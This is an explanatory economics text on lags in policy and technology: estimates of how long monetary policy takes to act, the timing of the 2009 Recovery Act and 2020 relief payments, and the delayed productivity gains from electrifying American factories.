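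The average of 29 months includes a correction for weaknesses in some of the studies. The uncorrected average of the 198 estimates was 33.5 months, according to Havranek and Rusnak's 2012 working paper. In 100 of them, prices fell and then levelled off or recovered, with the low point after 18.2 months on average. In the other 98, prices were still falling at the end of the period the study looked ahead, which was usually five years. Havranek and Rusnak counted the last month of that period as the lag, so these 98 lags, which averaged 49.1 months, reflect how far ahead the researchers looked rather than when prices stopped falling.

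Studies that track the effects of rate rises over a longer period can find even longer lags. The American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* describes San Francisco Fed research in which a one-point rise in interest rates leaves output about 5 per cent lower after 12 years, because firms invest less and productivity suffers.

The estimates in the review had a standard deviation of 19 months. This spread combines differences between countries, methods and periods, so it does not measure a variable lag in Friedman's sense. His range of 6 to 29 months described successive business cycles in one country.

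### When the clock starts

In July 2023 Waller disputed the view of many commentators that most of the effect of the previous year's rises was still to come, partly because he thought the lag should be counted from an earlier date. Federal Reserve officials had signalled that rates would rise, and the yield on two-year government bonds went from 0.25 per cent in September 2021 to about 2 per cent by the March 2022 meeting, which meant that many borrowers were already paying more. The policy rate did not pass 2 per cent until the end of July 2022. Waller estimated that the signalling took about six months off the usual lag of 12 to 24 months.

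Doh and Foerster had made a similar point in December 2022. They measured policy with a "proxy" rate based on public and private borrowing costs, which had reached about 2 per cent before the first official rise. In the period since 2009, a surprise increase in this rate had its largest effect on inflation after four quarters, compared with more than twelve before 2009. They used the proxy for both periods, so measuring from an earlier date does not by itself explain the shorter lag. But the uncertainty around the newer estimate is wide, and they found no significant change in the response of unemployment.

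A rough calculation suggests that investors expected only about half of the tightening. Ignoring any extra return for holding a longer bond, the two-year yield of 2 per cent in March 2022 implies that they expected the policy rate to average about 2 per cent over the next two years, but it averaged about 3.9 per cent. In a model that New York Fed (2023) economists used to study the same episode, the largest surprises, of about one point each, came in the last quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2023. They concluded that the public had not anticipated the aggressive pace of the rises. Waller's head start is plausible for the first two points of tightening, but much less plausible for the remaining three.

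Higher bond yields also take time to reach households and firms. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, told Axios that "contracts reprice much more slowly" than markets (*In monetary policy, it's all about the lags*, 2023).

Promises about future policy can also lengthen the inside lag. In September 2020 the Federal Reserve said it would keep rates near zero until inflation was on course to exceed 2 per cent "for some time". Waller (2026), in *Two Thoughts on the Transmission of Monetary Policy*, says that this promise unnecessarily delayed the first rise as inflation climbed during 2021. In the New York Fed's model, output would have been about 2 per cent lower by mid-2022 if officials had followed their own framework flexibly and started raising rates in the second quarter of 2021. Inflation would have been little different, though the model assumes only a weak link between output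 and prices.

### First effects and last effects

The shortest estimates of the lag come from daily data. In Spain, Buda and colleagues found a significant fall in output within a week of a surprise tightening by the European Central Bank. After 68 days output was down 0.75 per cent, close to the first year's largest fall of 0.83 per cent, on day 330. Businesses that sell to consumers responded within about a month, and suppliers further up the chain took about two. Employment had fallen only 0.18 per cent after a year and was still falling. A central bank may therefore see spending slow within a few months, well before the effects on jobs and prices that it ultimately cares about.

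Aruoba and Drechsel (2024), in *The Long and Variable Lags of Monetary Policy*, studied 136 categories of American consumer prices from 1982 to 2008 and found one of the longest lags. After a one-point rise in interest rates, the overall price level was not significantly lower until 43 months later, and its largest fall came after 54 months. Clothing and footwear prices fell fairly quickly, while used-car prices rose at first, and these movements partly cancelled out in the total. Recalculating the total with recent spending patterns, which include more services, did not make the response faster. Applied to 2022 and 2023, these estimates imply that the full effect on prices would not appear until 2026 or 2027.

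The San Francisco Fed studied the same number of categories with a similar method and found that it took a little over 24 months for the overall price level to fall below where it would have been without a rate rise. Much of the gap between this and Aruoba and Drechsel's 43 months may come from how the studies define the end of the lag. The 24 months end when the central estimate of the effect on prices drops below zero, while the 43 months end when researchers can be confident that the true effect is below zero, which depends partly on how noisy the data are. The two studies also used different measures of surprise.

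| Source | Measure of policy | What marks the end of the lag | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buda and colleagues | Market surprise at an announcement | Output first falls significantly | Within a week |
| Doh and Foerster, since 2009 | Surprise in borrowing costs | Largest effect on inflation | 12 months |
| San Francisco Fed | Policy rate, compared with staff forecasts | Price level first below its no-rise path | Just over 24 months |
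| Havranek and Rusnak | Surprise in the policy rate | Lowest price level | 29 months |
| Aruoba and Drechsel | Surprise in the policy rate | Price level first significantly lower | 43 months |
| Aruoba and Drechsel | Surprise in the policy rate | Lowest price level | 54 months |

Counting from the announcement shortens the lag by about six months, while changing the outcome or the end point can change it by years. These choices do not explain all the differences between estimates, since even estimates of a single measure, the time until the price level is lowest, range from 29 to 54 months in the table.

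### Forecasts for 2024 and 2025

On 21 November 2023 New York Fed economists published results from two models. *A Bayesian VAR Model Perspective on the Lagged Effect of Monetary Policy* describes one of them, a vector autoregression with 35 variables. It forecast that output would start falling in early 2024, that employment would fall and unemployment rise, and that core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, would be below 2 per cent in 2024 and 2025.

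Output actually grew 2.8 per cent in 2024 and about 2 per cent in 2025. Core inflation stayed above 2.5 per cent. Unemployment did rise, as the forecast had predicted, and was about 4.5 per cent by late 2025, but employment kept growing in 2024. In December 2025 investors still saw the data as "consistent with a resilient economy", according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2025).

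This forecast was clearly wrong, but that does not prove that the lag was short. In 2022 and 2023 the economy had already grown faster than the model predicted, which the New York Fed economists attributed to unusually strong demand. If demand stayed strong in 2024, it could have hidden a delayed effect of the rate rises.

In the second model, the effect of the rises peaked in mid-2023, when output was about 1.25 per cent lower than it would have been under the Federal Reserve's usual rule. After that, growth was higher than it would otherwise have been because the effect was fading, so in this model the rises could not have caused a slump in 2024.

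The Chicago Fed's *Past and Future Effects of the Recent Monetary Policy Tightening* (2023) used a third model, which included surveys of forecasters' expectations. The model estimated that by the third quarter of 2023, about 65 per cent of the eventual effect on output and 75 per cent of the effect on prices had occurred, but only 40 per cent of the effect on hours worked. It correctly forecast that there would be no recession, but it also forecast that consumer price inflation would fall below 2.3 per cent by mid-2024, when the actual rate was about 3 per cent.

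The Chicago model put output 5.4 per cent lower by the third quarter of 2023, more than four times the New York figure. Part of the gap arises because Chicago compared the actual economy with one in which rates stayed near zero, while New York compared it with one in which the Federal Reserve raised rates more slowly.

Romer and Romer had also expected large effects in 2023 and 2024. After the past tightenings they identified, unemployment rose by up to 1.6 percentage points and output fell by 4.4 per cent, relative to what would otherwise have happened. Waller thinks the labour market was different this time. In early 2022 there were two vacancies for every unemployed worker, so employers could cut vacancies instead of laying people off. If he is right, economists who waited for unemployment to jump were wrong more about the size of the effect than about its timing.

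Waller's own forecast was not especially accurate either. In July 2023 he argued that the previous year's rises had already had most of their effect and that two more quarter-point rises would be needed to bring inflation down. The Federal Reserve made only one, and core inflation still fell from just over 4 per cent in mid-2023 to about 3 per cent at the end of the year, although recovering supply chains probably helped.

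### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer research has not narrowed the range of estimated lags. *Monetary Shocks and Inflation* (Haas, Hoyos and colleagues, 2025) found that, across many countries, the price level is lowest six months after a rate rise and the effect fades within 18 months. The effects were stronger in poorer countries and when inflation was high, so the average may not apply to the United States. *Large SVARs* (2025), which used a model of the US economy, also found faster effects than the traditional view implies, with unemployment jumping immediately.

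The largest review of the evidence, *Interest rate hikes are less powerful in reducing inflation than conventional wisdom suggests* (Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues, 2025), combined nearly 5,000 estimates from 409 studies. On average, output was lowest two years after a rate rise, and prices were lowest after four to five years.

They also found strong signs that researchers prefer to publish the results that theory predicts. A statistically significant fall in output after two years was about 35 times as likely to be published as a significant rise. Correcting for this bias lowered their estimate of the average peak effect of a one-point rise in interest rates from 1 per cent to about 0.25 per cent for output, and from 0.75 per cent to about 0.15 per cent for prices. The bias was strongest at the horizons where economists expect the largest effects, so it may have distorted the reported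 timing as well as the size of the effects.

Part of the variation may be predictable. Waller had argued that large shocks work faster, because people ignore small changes in interest rates but notice large ones, and because firms change prices more often when inflation is high. Bobasu, Ciccarelli and colleagues found in *Why monetary policy hits harder after big shocks* (2026) that a rate rise of a given size lowered euro area inflation more, and output less, in 2022 and 2023 than before. *Are there asymmetries in euro area monetary policy transmission?* (2026) found that a surprise tightening three times as large as a moderate one lowered output by almost twice as much per unit of tightening. Both results are about the strength of policy's effects, and stronger effects do not necessarily arrive sooner.

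American evidence suggests the opposite for the first months of the episode. Barrett and Platzer (2026), in *Has the Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy Changed Since 2022?*, found that activity and inflation responded slowly to the 2022 rises, and that policy had only about 75 per cent of its usual effect between February and July of that year. An earlier version, Barrett and Platzer (2024), also found that the Federal Reserve's communication had less effect than usual in 2021, when Waller's head start began.

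## The US Recovery Act of 2009

The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act (the Recovery Act) was a package of tax cuts and government spending expected to cost $787 billion. President Barack Obama signed it on 17 February 2009, fourteen months into the longest American recession since the Second World War. The lag in paying it out is unusually easy to follow because the Congressional Budget Office forecast when the government would pay out each part, and government statisticians later recorded when it did.

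### Fourteen months from recession to law

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2007 | The recession begins |
| 13 February 2008 | A first, smaller stimulus becomes law |
| 26 September 2008 | A second stimulus passes the House but stalls in the Senate |
| 1 December 2008 | The National Bureau of Economic Research announces that a recession began a year earlier |
| 26 January 2009 | The Recovery Act goes before the House |
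| 17 February 2009 | The act becomes law |
| June 2009 | The recession ends |
| December 2009 | The number of people on payrolls reaches its lowest point |
| 20 September 2010 | The bureau announces that the recession ended fifteen months earlier |

Official recognition of the recession came late partly because the data conflicted. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008), employers had cut jobs every month since December 2007, but national output, as then measured, rose slightly in both of the first two quarters of 2008.

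Politicians acted before the announcement. The Congressional Research Service's *American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009 (P.L. 111-5)* records that President George W. Bush signed a package of tax rebates and investment incentives two months after the recession began. The package reduced tax revenue by $152 billion that fiscal year. Congress had therefore recognized early that the economy was weak, though not how bad the slump would become.

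Lawmakers took longer to agree on a larger response. In September 2008 the House passed a stimulus of roughly $60 billion, but Bush threatened a veto and a similar Senate bill got 52 of the 60 votes it needed. Senators proposed a $100 billion version in November, but it did not pass. After a new Congress and president took office, the Recovery Act took only 22 days from introduction to signature, partly because lawmakers could build on the earlier bills. They therefore took three weeks to act, counting from the final bill, or nearly five months, counting from the first attempt.

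### When the money went out

Douglas Elmendorf, the director of the Congressional Budget Office, sent Congress a forecast four days before the Act was signed. These are some of its figures, in billions of dollars (Elmendorf, 2009). US fiscal years end on 30 September. The tax credit's figures come from Congress's tax committee staff.

| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
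| Whole act (effect on the deficit) | 185 | 399 | 134 | 69 | 787 |
| Unemployment benefits | 17.0 | 20.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 39.2 |
| Fiscal relief for states | 33.9 | 43.9 | 11.8 | 0.4 | 90.0 |
| Main tax credit for workers | 19.9 | 66.1 | 30.2 | 0 | 116.2 |
| Highway construction | 2.8 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 12.4 | 27.5 |
| Energy efficiency and renewable energy | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 |

The forecast for the whole act was quite accurate. It implied that 74 per cent of the cost would come before October 2010, and the Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Impact of ARRA Employment and Economic Output* later put the actual share at about 70 per cent of a slightly larger total. Excluding the tax cuts, spending reached $494 billion by September 2011, 4 per cent more than forecast, according to Government Executive's *Agency stimulus spending slightly higher than predicted* (2012).

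Annual figures are too coarse to compare with a recession that ended in June. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, published quarterly figures in *Effect of the ARRA on Selected Federal Government Sector Transactions*. The table below converts them from annual rates into billions of dollars paid or forgone in each quarter.

| | By the end of June 2009 | July to December 2009 | 2010 |
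|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cuts | 33.9 | 54.4 | 128.9 |
| Benefits and payments to people | 27.3 | 46.9 | 65.7 |
| Aid for states' running costs | 30.3 | 40.0 | 101.0 |
| Grants for roads and public transport | 0.5 | 8.3 | 23.7 |
| Federal purchases of goods and services | 0.3 | 7.2 | 22.2 |

Including some smaller items, about $97 billion, or roughly 12 per cent of the eventual total, had gone out by the time the recession ended. Almost none of it was for construction.

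Most of the stimulus therefore came after the recession, but not necessarily too late. A recession ends when the economy stops shrinking, which can be long before it recovers. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement September 20, 2010* (2010) put output in the second quarter of 2010 at 1.3 per cent below its 2007 peak. Unemployment was still 8.2 per cent in mid-2012. By Friedman's 1953 test, a policy steadies the economy if it adds to income while income is below normal, and money spent in 2010 met that condition.

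The slump's severity helped keep the Recovery Act from coming too late. Ramey (2021) notes in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Infrastructure Investment* that the average postwar American recession has lasted 11 months. After a shorter and milder recession, a law that took fourteen months to pass could easily have added to demand when the economy no longer needed it.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act on Employment* estimates that the effect on output peaked in the first half of 2010 and that the effect on jobs began to fade at the end of that year. The effect on output peaked about a year after the signing and at least two years after the recession began, so the inside lag was at least as long as the outside lag.

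### Friedman's ranking put to the test

In 1948 Friedman expected government purchases to be the slowest measure to start but the quickest to work after that. He wrote that officials could not raise spending overnight unless their only criterion was the number of names on the payroll. His prediction of a slow start held up well. Highway money has to pass through several levels of government, and somebody has to plan the work, invite bids and sign contracts before a crew can begin.

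Supporters of the act hoped to avoid this delay by choosing "shovel-ready" projects, and they had some success. Ramey reports that the government had spent just over half the highway money by June 2010, while Elmendorf's forecast implied 35 per cent by that September. Even so, the government took until mid-2012 to spend nearly all the money.

The fastest parts of the act used existing payment systems. Almost all the aid that states received in the first quarter of 2009 was for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The federal government paid a larger share of the programme's bills. More than half of the benefits paid in the second quarter came from one-off payments of $250 to pensioners, veterans and others whom the government was already paying.

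Tax cuts also started sooner than Friedman's ranking would suggest. By the second quarter of 2009 they had reached $27 billion a quarter, the same as at the end of the year.

It is harder to check whether purchases work fastest once they start. Their direct effect has almost no lag by definition, because a road crew's work counts as output when the crew does it. Aid to states is hard to rank, because a state might use it to keep teachers it would otherwise have dismissed, which helps at once, or might put it into reserves. The main studies of the act mostly estimate how many jobs each kind of money supported, rather than how soon. But Friedman's overall doubt about purchases looks justified here. Grants for roads and public transport came to only $3.4 billion in the third quarter of 2009, two quarters after the tax cuts and state aid began, and as Ramey notes, they did not peak until a year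 later.

### Measures that act before they begin

A delayed measure can also affect the economy during the delay. Leeper, Walker and Yang studied this in *Government investment and fiscal stimulus* (2010), using a model of the American economy that they estimated on data from 1960 to 2008. In their slowest case, a project such as a road takes three years to build and can't be used until it is finished. If Congress authorises $12 billion, the government spends nothing in the first quarter, $1 billion in each of the next three, and $1.125 billion in each of the last eight.

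People in the model know the road is coming and expect to be richer once it opens, so they feel less need to work now. Firms expect new factories and lorries to earn more once the road is there, and they can build a factory faster than the government can build a highway, so they delay investing. Both responses reduce output in the meantime.

The table gives the extra output per dollar that the government has spent so far. "Less productive" means that 1 per cent more public capital raises output by 0.05 per cent, and "more productive" means 0.1 per cent.

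| Time to complete the project | After one year, less productive | After one year, more productive | Long run, less productive | Long run, more productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 1.14 |
| One year | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 1.11 |
| Three years | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.90 |

With a three-year delay, a more useful road provides less stimulus in the first year because people have more to wait for. A government that wants jobs this year should therefore choose different projects from one that wants good roads.

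The model probably exaggerates this for 2009. In it, employment depends largely on how much people want to work, and few of the unemployed in 2009 were choosing not to work until roads improved. When Ramey added delays to a model in which weak demand can leave people without work, the extra output in the first year fell from $1.12 to $0.08 for each dollar that Congress authorised. Part of the fall occurs because she divides by money authorised rather than money spent, but firms in her model also invest less while they wait.

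Tax cuts can have the same problem. In 2001 Congress passed cuts to be phased in over several years. Suppose a self-employed builder pays 30 per cent tax this year and will pay 25 per cent next year. A job worth $1,000 leaves her $700 if she does it now and $750 if she waits, so she gains 7 per cent by putting it off. Christopher House and Matthew Shapiro argued in 2006 that such postponement slowed the recovery from the 2001 recession, as Leeper and colleagues report.

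The size of this effect depends on how many people can choose when to work or invest. Most employees cannot move their hours from one year to the next, but firms have more freedom over when they produce and buy equipment. Where the effect occurs, the tax cut reduces economic activity before it takes effect, although it was meant to increase it. The rate rises announced in 2022, by contrast, pushed up borrowing costs early, as the Federal Reserve wanted.

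### How many jobs the act supported

The act required many recipients of its money to report the jobs they funded. These counts were a poor measure of the act's effect. They covered only about a fifth of the act, leaving out tax cuts and benefits, and did not include the jobs created when newly paid workers spent their wages. They also included some jobs that would have existed anyway.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated the act's effects using models and evidence from earlier policies. For each type of spending or tax cut, it multiplied the amount paid by a range of assumed effects on output per dollar, then converted the result into jobs. It estimated that in the last quarter of 2009, between 1.0 and 2.1 million more people had work because of the act, and output was 1.5 to 3.5 per cent higher. This method cannot show whether the act worked, because the results depend on the effects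 assumed for each dollar. The office acknowledged that data from after 2009 added little, since nobody could observe the economy without the act.

Other economists compared places that received different amounts. States with more unemployment received more benefits, so a simple comparison would wrongly make the stimulus look harmful. To avoid this, Chodorow-Reich (2019), in *Geographic Cross-Sectional Fiscal Spending Multipliers*, used only differences that came from fixed formulas, such as those based on a state's Medicaid spending before the recession or its miles of federal highway. He found that an extra dollar raised a state's output by about $1.80.

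That estimate compares states, so it leaves out anything that affected them all equally, such as higher future taxes or a central bank response. Chodorow-Reich argues that the national effect would be at least about $1.70 if the central bank did not raise interest rates in response. This was a reasonable assumption for 2009, when the Federal Reserve held its rate near zero.

Studies with similar methods reached less favourable results. In an abstract reprinted by the Mises Institute, James Feyrer and Bruce Sacerdote reported one extra job for every $170,000 when they compared states, and one for about every $400,000 when they followed states over time. They estimated that each dollar of stimulus added $0.50 to $1.00 to output. Infrastructure spending and support for poor households had strong effects, but education grants seemed to create no jobs. *Excess Capacity and Heterogeneity in the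 Fiscal Multiplier* (Dube, Kaplan and Zipperer, 2014) compared counties within the same state and found that each $100,000 created one year of work at the peak, and three-quarters of a year on average over two years.

The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Update on the Economic Effects of ARRA* cites a tally by the journalist Dylan Matthews in which six of nine studies found a significant positive effect and three found an effect that was small or impossible to detect. The act probably raised employment, but its cost per job remains uncertain, with plausible figures differing several-fold.

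Critics also pointed to the government's forecast. Two of Obama's economists, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, had predicted that unemployment would be about 7.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2010 if the act passed. In July it was 9.5 per cent. The act may have done less than they expected, or the slump may have been worse than they knew when they made the forecast, and the unemployment rate alone is not enough to tell which.

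The critics' case on timing was stronger, at least for construction. In *New CBO Report Confirms Suspicions About Stimulus Plan*, Hodge objected that only 15 per cent of the spending in the House's version would occur before October 2009 and about half would come after September 2010. He left out the tax cuts, which were faster, and Congress then changed the bill. In the final act, about 41 per cent of the spending, but only 26 per cent of the total cost, was due after September 2010. The Mercatus Center warned more generally that the economy may recover before projects begin, since even highway maintenance often takes up to a year to start, but the economy had still not recovered in 2010.

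### Automatic stabilisers and the payments of 2020

Some fiscal support needs no new law, because some taxes and benefits change automatically when people's incomes change. Economists call these automatic stabilisers, and Friedman's 1948 plan included them. Suppose a worker earns $4,000 a month, pays $800 in tax and then loses her job. If she receives $1,600 a month in unemployment benefit, her income after tax falls from $3,200 to $1,600. The government absorbs the other $2,400 of the $4,000 loss. When she finds work, the support stops automatically.

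In the first quarter of 2009, before the Recovery Act had added any money, American unemployment programmes paid out about $26 billion. Not all of that was automatic, because Congress had extended benefits in 2008. Ordinary benefits usually last only about six months, so in a long slump they run out unless lawmakers extend them.

A law can also let stimulus grow with a slump without Congress having to revise it. The Recovery Act set the terms for extra unemployment benefits but did not fix the number of people who would claim them. According to budget office findings that the Washington Examiner quotes, the benefits cost more than forecast because more people lost their jobs and stayed out of work for longer.

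In 2020 Congress acted almost as quickly. The economy peaked in February, and President Donald Trump signed a relief law on 27 March. The first payments, of up to $1,200 per adult, reached bank accounts in mid-April.

Policymakers recognised the recession almost immediately because its cause was obvious. Governments were closing businesses to slow the spread of Covid-19, and millions of people were claiming unemployment benefits each week. The National Bureau of Economic Research announced the recession on 8 June, faster than in 2008 but too late to matter. Frankel, a former member of its dating committee, wrote that "We all knew about the recession already". There were no conflicting output figures to argue over, and the Senate passed the law by 96 votes to none. The payments were simple to make because the tax authority already had many people's bank details and had sent rebates in 2008.

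Even then, the payments arrived only just before the recession ended in April, when the economy reached its low point. Output and employment were still far below normal, so the money could still help. But many shops and restaurants were closed, and households saved part of the money and spent it later, which lengthened the outside lag.

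## Electric power in American factories, 1880s to 1920s

Electric power took far longer to affect American manufacturing than the Recovery Act took to affect output. Companies began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but factory productivity growth did not jump until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous with *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), published when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. He argued that electric motors brought large gains only after manufacturers had redesigned their factories around them.

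### From one steam engine to many motors

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how one engine drove every machine in a typical steam-powered factory. The engine turned iron or steel "line shafts", usually about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, while other belts ran through holes in the ceiling to the floors above. To start a machine, a worker used a clutch or shifted its belt onto a turning pulley.

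The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use. Estimates from the time suggest that turning the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power, so a 300-horsepower engine might deliver only 75 to 200 horsepower to the machines. If the engine or a line shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or the whole factory.

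Manufacturers probably first ran machinery with electric motors in 1883. Those motors were usually under one horsepower. Frank Sprague, who had worked for Thomas Edison, introduced reliable larger ones in 1885. In 1889, motors in American factories had a total capacity of only about 15,000 horsepower, according to the economic historian Richard Du Boff, whose figures Devine uses. That was about 0.25 per cent of the capacity that drove factory machinery. More than a quarter of this electric capacity was in printing and publishing, where clean and steady power was especially useful.

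Many early users put a motor where the steam engine had been. The Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, installed two motors in its basement, next to the old engines. One drove 1,200 looms and the other 500, through the existing shafts. The mill could now use cheap water power from a dam upriver, but the machines stood in the same rows and the shafts still wasted power.

In the 1890s some engineers began to divide factories into groups of machines, each with its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each. With this "group drive", a manager could shut down one department while the others kept working. Factories typically used 20 to 25 per cent less coal than when a single steam engine drove all the machines. Factory buildings could also take new shapes. In 1897 the Keating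 Wheel Company built a plant with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to drive with belts from a central shaft.

The last step, "unit drive", gave each machine its own motor and removed the line shafts. Devine reports that it often took five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive. Machines in a group could share a smaller motor because they rarely all needed full power at once. For example, ten machines that each need at most 6 horsepower but average only 1 might share a 12-horsepower motor. With unit drive, they would need ten 6-horsepower motors, or 60 horsepower in total. Engineers still recommended group drive for many purposes in 1926, and Devine concludes that unit drive became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War.

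### What separate motors allowed

Once each machine had its own motor, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved steadily through the plant without doubling back. This saved a lot of labour. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites Harry Jerome's 1934 estimate that moving materials accounted for over a fifth of the average factory's wage bill.

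Factories no longer needed several floors close to a central engine. Firms could spread production over a single storey and build more lightly, since walls and roofs did not have to support heavy shafts. Removing the belts made room for overhead cranes, better lighting and sometimes skylights. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building.

If a motor failed or needed repair, only the machine it drove had to stop. A firm could also rearrange or extend one department while the rest of the plant kept running. Machines ran at steadier speeds because there were no long belts to slip.

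The direct saving on power was small compared with the gains in output. Energy usually made up between 0.5 and 3 per cent of production costs, so even a 25 per cent cut in fuel use would save less than 1 per cent of those costs. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers that output had often risen by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. The firms had chosen to electrify and were pleased with the results, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

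### David's dates and figures

David measured the lag from the first central power stations, which he dated to 1881. Eighteen years later, in 1899, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity driving factory machinery. Their share reached about half only around 1920, when productivity growth took off.

The growth rates below are calculated from John Kendrick's indexes, which Devine reprints.

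| US manufacturing | Electric share of drive capacity at end of period | Output per hour, growth per year | Output per unit of capital, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | 25% | 1.3% | −1.6% |
| 1909–1919 | 53% | 1.1% | −1.9% |
| 1919–1929 | 78% | 5.6% | +4.3% |

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found the same break in total factor productivity, which had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. The year 1919 is an awkward starting point because the economy was still adjusting to peace. But when they fitted trends to annual labour productivity figures, growth still rose from 1.5 per cent a year before the war to 5.1 per cent in the 1920s.

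Electric motors probably did a smaller share of the work than their share of capacity suggests. Damron, citing Du Boff, points out that manufacturers used a larger part of the available horsepower from steam engines than from electric motors, so motors may still have been doing less than half of the work when they reached half of capacity.

To link the motors to the surge, David compared the spread of what he called secondary motors, which ran machinery inside the plant, with the increase in productivity growth in each industry. Total factor productivity growth in manufacturing rose by about 5 percentage points between the 1910s and the 1920s, and the spread of these motors could statistically account for about 2.5 points of that rise.

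That is only a correlation. An industry with fast-growing sales builds new factories, which have newer machines and better layouts as well as motors, so some of the 2.5 points may be due to those other improvements.

David and Wright added evidence that the surge was broad. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, and in the other, transport equipment, productivity had already been growing exceptionally fast. Capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 groups, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909. One would expect this decline if manufacturers were removing heavy shafts and keeping their machines busier. A broad surge suggests a common cause, though that cause may not be electricity.

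### Why manufacturers waited

Many old factories were still worth running. Suppose a steam-powered factory spends $90 on labour, materials and fuel for each batch of goods, and its building and engine cost another $10 a batch, which the owner has already paid. A new electric factory would spend $81 a batch on labour, materials and power, plus $12 on the building and motors. A firm that needs a new factory should choose the electric one, at $93 instead of $100. But a firm that already has the steam factory should keep it, because closing it would not recover the $10, and the $90 it spends to run the factory is less than the $93 total for a new electric one.

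North Carolina's cotton mills followed much the same pattern. Damron found that after 1915 new mills overwhelmingly chose electricity, while many older ones kept their steam engines or water wheels. Of the 136 mills that opened after 1919, all but 19 used electricity, and three of those 19 had bought an existing factory. Massachusetts had an older textile industry, and in 1929 its cotton mills bought only 41 per cent of their power from electric companies, compared with 77 per cent in North Carolina. The investment boom of the 1920s would have sped up the change across the country, because firms were building new plants anyway.

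The price of power was another obstacle. Factories bought the electricity for 36 per cent of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57 per cent in 1919, and generated the rest themselves. Between those years, power companies adopted large steam turbines, which were cheaper to build and run. David and Wright report that electricity rates fell substantially in real terms after 1914–17.

The price of electricity mattered even though energy was at most about 3 per cent of costs in Devine's sources. Halving the price would have saved a typical manufacturer 1.5 per cent at best. A firm that could not buy electricity had to buy a generator and something to turn it, and many small firms could not afford that. Some rented space in large buildings where the landlord supplied power from a shared shaft. Power companies made electric drive possible for these small firms for the first time.

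Regulation affected the price of electricity. A large turbine produced cheap power only if the company had enough customers to keep it in steady use, which favoured networks that served whole regions. Town and city governments regulated the early power companies. David and Wright argue that political changes largely freed the companies from this local control and put them under state regulation, which helped investors to finance regional networks.

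Manufacturers also lacked people who knew how to design an electric factory. David stressed that the general idea was not enough, because architects and engineers had to work out the details for many kinds of plant. Training enough of them took time. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and doing the engineering and installation for free, which suggests that customers could not easily do this work themselves.

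The machines had to change as well. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their products for separate motors. The cheapest and simplest motors ran on alternating current and could not easily change speed. They became more useful as factories adopted specialised machines that needed only a narrow range of speeds. This design work was complementary investment, the kind of spending behind the productivity J-curve.

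### Earlier gains near cheap power

The gains may have come sooner in some places than national figures suggest. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) looked for early gains in census data on 142 industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. They had electricity use by county and industry only for 1920, so they used distance from a hydroelectric plant instead. Long-distance transmission was difficult and expensive, and they found that the benefit of being near a plant faded beyond about 70 kilometres.

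They tested whether industries that used a lot of power pulled further ahead of other industries in counties near hydropower than elsewhere. If output per worker grew 10 percentage points more in high-power industries than in others near hydropower, but only 3 points more elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 7 points. They did not simply compare counties near hydropower with other counties, because a river might help local industry in other ways. Their method removes the effect of anything that helped all industries in a county equally, or helped one industry equally everywhere.

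The actual effect was about 4 per cent by 1900 and 11 per cent by 1920, where it stayed until 1940. These figures are for an industry that used more power than three-quarters of all industries, relative to one that used more than only a quarter. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without regard to location, they found no gain before 1930. They concluded that expensive or unavailable electricity had held manufacturers back more than the need to reorganise.

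Firms near hydropower reorganised quickly. Within about ten years they had more capital per worker, a smaller share of skilled craftsmen and a wider range of occupations. A textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, was already running on electric motors in 1894. Its owners had accepted the most expensive of several bids for an electric system because they could not easily carry power mechanically from the water wheels to the mill. General Electric designed new alternating-current motors for the mill, reportedly at least six times as powerful as anything it had built before, and hung seventeen of them from the ceiling.

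The evidence that some places gained before the national surge is fairly strong, but the evidence that they gained as early as 1900, twenty years before it, is weaker. The main measure uses a 1912 map of hydroelectric plants, some of which may not have existed in 1900. When Fiszbein and colleagues instead used a list of 44 plants from 1900, the results were much noisier, although they still found gains by 1920.

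Damron used state reports from 1905 to 1926 to follow 714 individual cotton mills in North Carolina. For the years from 1912 when the mills reported output, he compared productivity changes in mills that adopted electricity with those in mills that did not. Adopting electricity raised output per worker by about 10 per cent and total factor productivity by about 9 per cent. Because the two gains are so similar, extra machines and horsepower can explain only a small part of the rise in output per worker.

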